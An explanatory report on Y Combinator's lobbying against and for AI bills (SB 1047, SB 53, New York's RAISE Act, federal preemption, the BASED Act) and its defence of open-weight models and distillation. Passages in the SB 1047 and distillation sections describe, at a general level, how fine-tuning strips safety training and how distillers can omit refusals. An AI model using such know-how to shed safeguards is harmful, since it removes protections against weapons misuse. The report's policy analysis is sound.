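The evaluations were a more serious problem for open models. The developer also had to give assurance about derivatives, including copies that strangers had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. The committee's staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens. By those figures, a stranger could alter a model with one 65-millionth as much text as its developer had used to train it. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, published by the education company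 DeepLearning.AI, adds that there is no known way to prevent people from removing an open model's safety training through fine-tuning.

SB 1047 would have come closer to banning open release for some models than for others. A developer could still have published a model that was incapable of critical harm even without its safeguards. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon once its safeguards were removed, the developer probably could not have released its weights, and Wiener's supporters would have considered that a success.

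### A startup with $500,000

The bill's threshold for covered models was $100 million in computing costs for training, 200 times Y Combinator's standard $500,000 investment in a startup.

In June, the rule on fine-tuning had a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations but no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching that threshold would cost $30 million. The startup's $500,000 would buy 5 × 10^23 operations, one sixtieth of the threshold. Computing power would have to become 60 times cheaper before the startup could reach it, even if it spent nothing on salaries.

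Andreessen Horowitz claimed that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. But the bill defined a developer as whoever did the original training or fine-tuned the model beyond the bill's limit. If a startup made smaller changes, the original developer remained responsible for the modified model. The firm also wrote that even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. As evidence, it cited companies that had raised that much from investors, but the bill's threshold applied to the computing cost of training a single model.

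Wiener's claim that the bill did not apply to startups was too broad, because a few startups raise enough to train models of that size. But it was true of companies just out of a Y Combinator batch, which have far less money than such training requires.

### What startups could have lost indirectly

The bill could have hurt even startups that had no duties under it. If Meta or another large developer stopped publishing its best open-weight models, startups that build on them would have to do without or pay for closed models. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM launched in 2023, argued that SB 1047 would "limit startups' access to advanced models, and increase reliance on proprietary systems". Y Combinator hinted at this when it wrote that open-source AI gives more people access to the technology, but it put more effort into warning founders that they might go to jail.

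The argument holds only if the models startups need would cross the threshold. The models they used in 2024 did not. Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open-weight model that summer, took roughly 4 × 10^25 operations to train, so startups could have kept using it even if the bill had become law. But Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the bill would have covered Meta's next large model.

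It also assumes that Meta would then have kept the model to itself. This is plausible, given the duty to vouch for versions made by strangers. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup, though a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to predict the worst. If tests had shown that a new model could help someone cause mass casualties, withholding it would have kept it from criminals as well as startups. The bill's effect would have been hardest to defend where developers withheld harmless models because their lawyers could not tell what "reasonable assurance" meant, and nobody knows how many models that would have affected.

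Even then, startups would have had older and smaller open models, as well as closed models from companies like OpenAI. Tan had warned against depending on such companies. Andreessen Horowitz added that startups might suddenly lose a closed model too if the attorney general had it shut down. After the July amendments, however, a court could order a shutdown only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

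This is a better argument than any in the letter except the one about the compute threshold. Lawmakers could have addressed it by limiting a developer's responsibility for versions of its model that other people fine-tune.

### The August amendments

Wiener wrote on July 1 that Y Combinator had been one of the first organizations he consulted in 2023, and that he was still waiting for its detailed suggestions. There is no public sign that it sent any. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, sent detailed proposals in July, and several of the changes made to the bill in August followed them.

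The Tech Policy Press tracker lists the main changes to the bill, which became public on August 15. They replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with civil penalties, which removed the basis for Y Combinator's claim about jail. They also eliminated the Frontier Model Division and much of the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Fine-tuning a model now had to cost more than $10 million, or 20 times Y Combinator's standard investment, to bring a developer under the bill.

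The legislature also replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care". Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?* reproduces the wording. The old phrase sounded like a promise about how the model would turn out. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, where a court asks whether the developer acted as a careful developer would have. The new standard was still somewhat vague. The legal publication Lawfare observed that it works less well when a profession disagrees about good practice, as software developers do.

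The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Of the Assembly's 80 members, 31 voted against it or did not vote. Y Combinator did not change its position, and on September 26 Tan wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, at Lowe's urging, asking him to veto the bill.

### The veto and Y Combinator's influence

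Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules that could adapt to the technology and were based on evidence of what AI systems can do, but he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

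Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill only partly matched Y Combinator's. Both criticized the use of computing power as a measure of danger. But if smaller models can be just as dangerous, the natural response is to regulate some of them too, and those are the models startups can afford to build. Newsom then convened a group of experts to work out a new framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill.

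Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe* (2024) gives the best account of Y Combinator's work behind the scenes. Lowe went through the list of the firm's companies and asked those the bill might affect to contact the Assembly's judiciary committee. He then invited every AI founder in Wiener's district to an event at Y Combinator's office in late July. More than 100 founders came to criticize the bill, and Lowe circulated a memo in Sacramento on their concerns, pointing out that most of the founders were Wiener's constituents.

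Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate who followed the bill closely, told Bloomberg that the campaign was particularly influential and that she had never seen the startup community join large companies in fighting a bill. Lowe said, "I like to think we had a big impact on that." Bloomberg noted that Newsom's explanation included many of the concerns founders had raised at the event, such as the bill's lack of flexibility.

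That overlap is weak evidence, because other opponents had the same concerns and some had voiced them earlier. The Assembly's June 18 analysis already quotes the California Chamber of Commerce on criminal liability, shutdowns, open-source models and the effect on startups. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, also opposed the bill. The National Venture Capital Association (2024) asked Newsom to veto it two weeks before Tan did. Some startups disagreed with Y Combinator, and the Assembly's list of the bill's supporters has several AI companies, including Elicit, which makes a research assistant.

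Y Combinator probably made the opposition more persuasive. Without the founders, Newsom would have heard mainly from large companies, their investors and their trade groups, and a veto would have been easier to portray as a favor to them. But Newsom did not mention Y Combinator in his veto message, and both houses passed the bill despite the firm's campaign. Y Combinator was able to mobilize founders quickly and get their views to lawmakers, but the public evidence does not show that Newsom would have signed the bill without their opposition.

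## State laws, preemption and open-weight models, 2025 and 2026

After the fight over SB 1047, Y Combinator also lobbied on AI through coalitions. The coalitions' statements are weaker evidence of Y Combinator's views than statements it made or signed itself.

### The American Innovators Network

Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) reported the launch of the American Innovators Network, a lobbying coalition, on April 2, 2025, the day of Y Combinator's competition summit in Washington. At launch, the network named as partners Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and three younger companies: Anyscale, which helps businesses run AI software across many computers; Sourcegraph, which makes programming tools; and Exowatt, an energy company. Lowe welcomed the network on Y Combinator's behalf, saying that "six or so huge companies" should not dictate policy in Washington and the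 states.

That June the American Innovators Network backed an attempt by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. It argued in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* that following different rules in every state had become "a complete barrier to entry for startups". That was an exaggeration, since Y Combinator alone was funding hundreds of AI startups a year.

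The network called the moratorium a "temporary pause". According to LawAI, a legal research group, this was a new name for what began as a ten-year ban. Supporters cut it to five years, exempted laws that apply to everyone, and tied it to new federal money for broadband. LawAI mainly objected that the moratorium would have removed nearly all state laws aimed at AI and replaced them "with nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out of the bill.

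The network supported the pause, but Y Combinator's name appears on the statement only in the list of partners, and Lowe's remarks at the launch did not mention preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The list had also grown to include Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. Scale was an unusual representative of little tech, since Meta agreed that same month to buy almost half of it for about $14 billion.

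### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million training AI models. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) says the bill would require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also bar them from releasing a model in New York if the model created an unreasonable risk of an incident involving more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

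The American Innovators Network sent lawmakers a memo opposing the RAISE Act and two other bills, one on AI ethics and transparency and one on disclosing training data. The network warned that the bills would restrict open-source development and strengthen big tech, as City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* reported. It also suggested that students could face rules meant for companies like OpenAI. Students fall below the RAISE Act's threshold of $100 million in training spending, so that warning could not have applied to it, though it may have fitted the other two bills better.

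The act could have covered a few unusually rich startups. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which has no revenue but is thought to be training large models. The ban on risky releases could also have discouraged developers from publishing open weights, because they cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it. That could have hurt startups far below the threshold, as SB 1047 might have done.

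Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 in 2025. One of the firms it hired, J Strategies, planned to recruit people to "champion responsible AI" and to organize petitions and community outreach. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that went to Google ads about the RAISE Act, and the ads appeared more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to Governor Kathy Hochul.

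Transformer named only Andreessen Horowitz as a backer of the network and did not say how much each partner contributed. But Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that both Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing the effort to persuade Hochul to veto the bill, which ties Y Combinator to the campaign more closely than its membership alone would.

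Alex Bores, the state assembly member who sponsored the act, said he had shared drafts with the leading AI companies before introducing it, and that some had responded in detail. He complained that "venture capital groups in California" had declined to propose changes and then spent money trying to defeat the bill. He did not name the groups, but Wiener had made a similar complaint about Y Combinator in 2024.

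Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments. Vanessa Day, executive director of American Innovators Network, said in the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that the network "ultimately" shared the act's aim of making AI more transparent, and thanked Hochul for amendments that recognized the needs of little tech. She still objected that the act added to a patchwork of state rules "for small developers to navigate", although small developers did not have to comply with it.

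### SB 53 and a national standard

California already had a similar law. Newsom had signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, at the end of September. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Most of it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 avoids most of what Y Combinator's founders had complained about in 2024. While the bill was still before the legislature, Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that it dropped SB 1047's liability for developers and did not restrict the release of models. A company could therefore publish an open-weight model without having to vouch for every version that others might make of it. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 training operations, which the founders had criticized, but the July 2025 version let the attorney general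 replace it with another measure.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different state ones. An order cannot preempt state laws by itself, so he told federal agencies to challenge them in court, deny some states broadband funding and consider federal disclosure rules. In a June 2026 review for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. It set up a task force that joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, and a court blocked the state from enforcing the law.

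Congress can go further. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. States could still apply their general laws and regulate how companies offer and use AI products.

That division does little for most startups directly. A typical Y Combinator company builds a product on someone else's model, so the state rules most likely to affect it are about how businesses use AI, for example in hiring or medicine. The draft would leave those rules in place. It is most likely to preempt laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly apply to the largest developers. Preempting those laws would help startups mainly if the laws were keeping developers from releasing models that startups could use.

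The American Innovators Network has asked for a similar division. Its *AI Entrepreneurs Need Champions in Congress* calls for a national policy on "the design, construction, and performance" of AI models, and Day said after the RAISE Act that New York should concentrate on harmful uses. Under that division, a startup selling an AI product nationwide could still face 50 sets of rules.

Some smaller technology companies want states to keep regulating AI. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, thinks states find better rules by trying different ideas at the same time. He proposes in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that Congress set minimum standards for dangers such as threats to national security and let states go further. He considers even the draft's three years of preemption too long.

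### Y Combinator's alliance with Wiener

In March 2026 Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, announced SB 1074, the BASED Act, at Y Combinator's San Francisco office. Y Combinator and Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill, meaning they formally backed it from outside the legislature.

SB 1074 covered platforms that had at least 100 million monthly users in the United States and were owned by companies worth at least $1 trillion. Economic Security California Action's *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026) explains that the bill would bar these companies from manipulating search results to favor their own products, using sellers' private data to build competing products, making customers buy other services to get access to a platform, or stopping people from transferring their own data. Consumers, businesses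 and the attorney general could sue.

In *The BASED Act Comes for Big Tech*, Tan defended the alliance as consistent with his opposition to SB 1047. He wrote that heavy regulation and monopolies both hurt founders, and that the difference was "who's creating it". His position on self-preferencing, at least, had not changed since 2024.

Tan was less consistent about what a legal threshold can do. He trusted SB 1074's $1 trillion minimum to protect startups, but Y Combinator had warned that SB 1047 might reach ordinary software despite that bill's $100 million minimum. He also argued for state action much as the RAISE Act's sponsors did. "DC couldn't get this done," Tan wrote. "California can." Bores likewise preferred a federal law but thought New York should act because Congress had not. Tan could answer that no startup would ever have to comply with a law for trillion-dollar companies, though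 very few startups would have had to comply with the RAISE Act either.

The bill stalled on April 20, when a California Senate committee split 3 to 3, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026). The law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *Latest California Antitrust Proposal Fails While Others Remain Under Consideration* that the state's law revision commission had studied the subject for years and chosen not to endorse a sweeping ban on self-preferencing. One of the firm's antitrust lawyers testified at the hearing.

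### The Little Tech Association and Chinese models

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled the best American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly because it feared a crippling cyberattack (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

A new group called the Little Tech Association wrote to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking for targeted safeguards instead. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* counted nearly 200 American startups behind the letters and named Y Combinator and Proton among the signatories. Neither is an American startup, because Y Combinator is an investor and Proton, which sells private email, is Swiss.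 Dozens of Silicon Valley's smaller companies, along with Y Combinator, had already organized against its giants in 2022, when they supported Senator Klobuchar's bill against self-preferencing, though The Next Web called the letters the first time this had happened.

MindStudio's *AI State Law Preemption Explained* reports that Y Combinator founded the association with other organizations, which it does not name. MindStudio sells software for building AI products, and its blog is a weak source for this claim, though the association's program is consistent with it. According to a description quoted in Silicon Florist's *Tired of Big Tech holding all of the power*, the association wants better access to capital and customers, freedom for workers to change jobs, lighter rules for small companies, and open systems and standards. Tan had asked Washington for much of this in 2024. The association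 calls itself "the actual voice" of founders, much as Lowe describes his own job.

The startups had good reason to fear a ban. Most American AI startups seem to use Chinese open weights somewhere in their products, according to Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm with its own interest in startups. Its *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a report that Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024.

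The same figures weaken the claim that open models free startups from dependence on a few suppliers. A startup can keep running a model it has already downloaded, whatever the developer does next, but it still relies on others to publish a better one. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, raised this reliance as a national problem in *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) and urged the Commerce Department to counter the spread of Chinese AI.

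### The July 2026 letter on open weights

On July 24, Y Combinator signed an open letter defending open-weight models. The version published in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network. Y Combinator belongs to the network but also signed under its own name.

The signatories first argued that a business can save money by running a small, specialized model for routine work and keeping the expensive ones for difficult problems. They also argued that a company that runs its own model keeps control of its data and can't easily become locked into one supplier. Finally, they said that if many organizations can build on advanced models, they can compete with one another instead of leaving the gains "concentrated in a few hands".

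Tan had been making the last two arguments since 2024, and his article on the BASED Act added a new example of dependence. He wrote that Anthropic had silently cut off outside programming tools that used its customers' login credentials, "killing OpenCode", a popular open-source project. OpenCode was still operating that summer, when it signed the open-weights letter. It probably survived because it also works with other companies' models, which supports Tan's advice about suppliers.

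The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control over a released model and others can modify it in ways that are hard to trace. They argued that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. This argument makes sense for cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. It works less well for biological weapons, which the letter does not mention, because developing and distributing a vaccine would still take months even if a hospital had the same model as a terrorist.

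They also compared open models with open-source software, in which outside programmers can find and fix flaws. Outsiders can test an open-weight model in ways its developer may not have tried. But they can't read a model's billions of numbers the way they would read code, and without the training data they may not learn why the model behaves as it does. A developer also can't force people to replace a dangerous model they have already downloaded.

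The largest closed-model companies did not sign the letter at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain most from a crackdown on open models. Two days earlier, Axios had reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune on July 23 that he did not support a ban on Chinese models, and OpenAI soon signed the letter.

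By August the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to more than 200 names, including Google and Amazon. Y Combinator was now on the same side as four of the five companies that Tan had wanted the BASED Act to restrain, all except Apple. Those four have their own reasons to support open models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, rent out the computers that other companies use to run them.

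### Distillation

The letter also defended distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a more capable AI model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs much less than discovering everything from scratch. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found the defense of distillation the only surprising part of the letter.

The signatories called distillation a widely used and legitimate technique, but accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a real concern. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for these cases, not sweeping restrictions. Anthropic, which did not sign, published its own position three days later. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

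In September 2026, days after US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, Tan said he would "do nothing" about it. Taken literally, that rules out even the targeted measures that his firm and the letter's other signatories had accepted.

One practical argument for his view is that distillation is hard to prevent. A proposal that Willison quoted in July called it nearly impossible to stop, because it consists of asking a model questions, as any customer does. The proposal called for Congress to bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. That would help American startups catch up with the closed laboratories. Doing nothing would not help them, because the laboratories could still enforce their terms. But large distillation operations are easier to detect than small ones, and a government can make copying slower and more expensive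 without stopping every case.

The main safety objection is that a model's safeguards do not automatically pass to the models distilled from it. A company like OpenAI can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters that block them. The filters stay on the company's servers, and a distiller can leave the refusals out of its training data, so the new model may learn to write sophisticated code without learning when to decline. The original model's refusals do limit what the copy can learn directly about weapons, but general skill in programming or biology can also serve harmful purposes.

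If the distiller then publishes the weights, anyone can remove any safeguards it did add. This is also true of an open model trained without distillation, so distillation adds danger mostly by letting developers with weaker safeguards catch up sooner. That gives governments and companies less time to prepare for what the best closed models can do.

Y Combinator has financial interests on both sides of this dispute, because distillation gives its startups cheaper models but could reduce the value of its stake in OpenAI.
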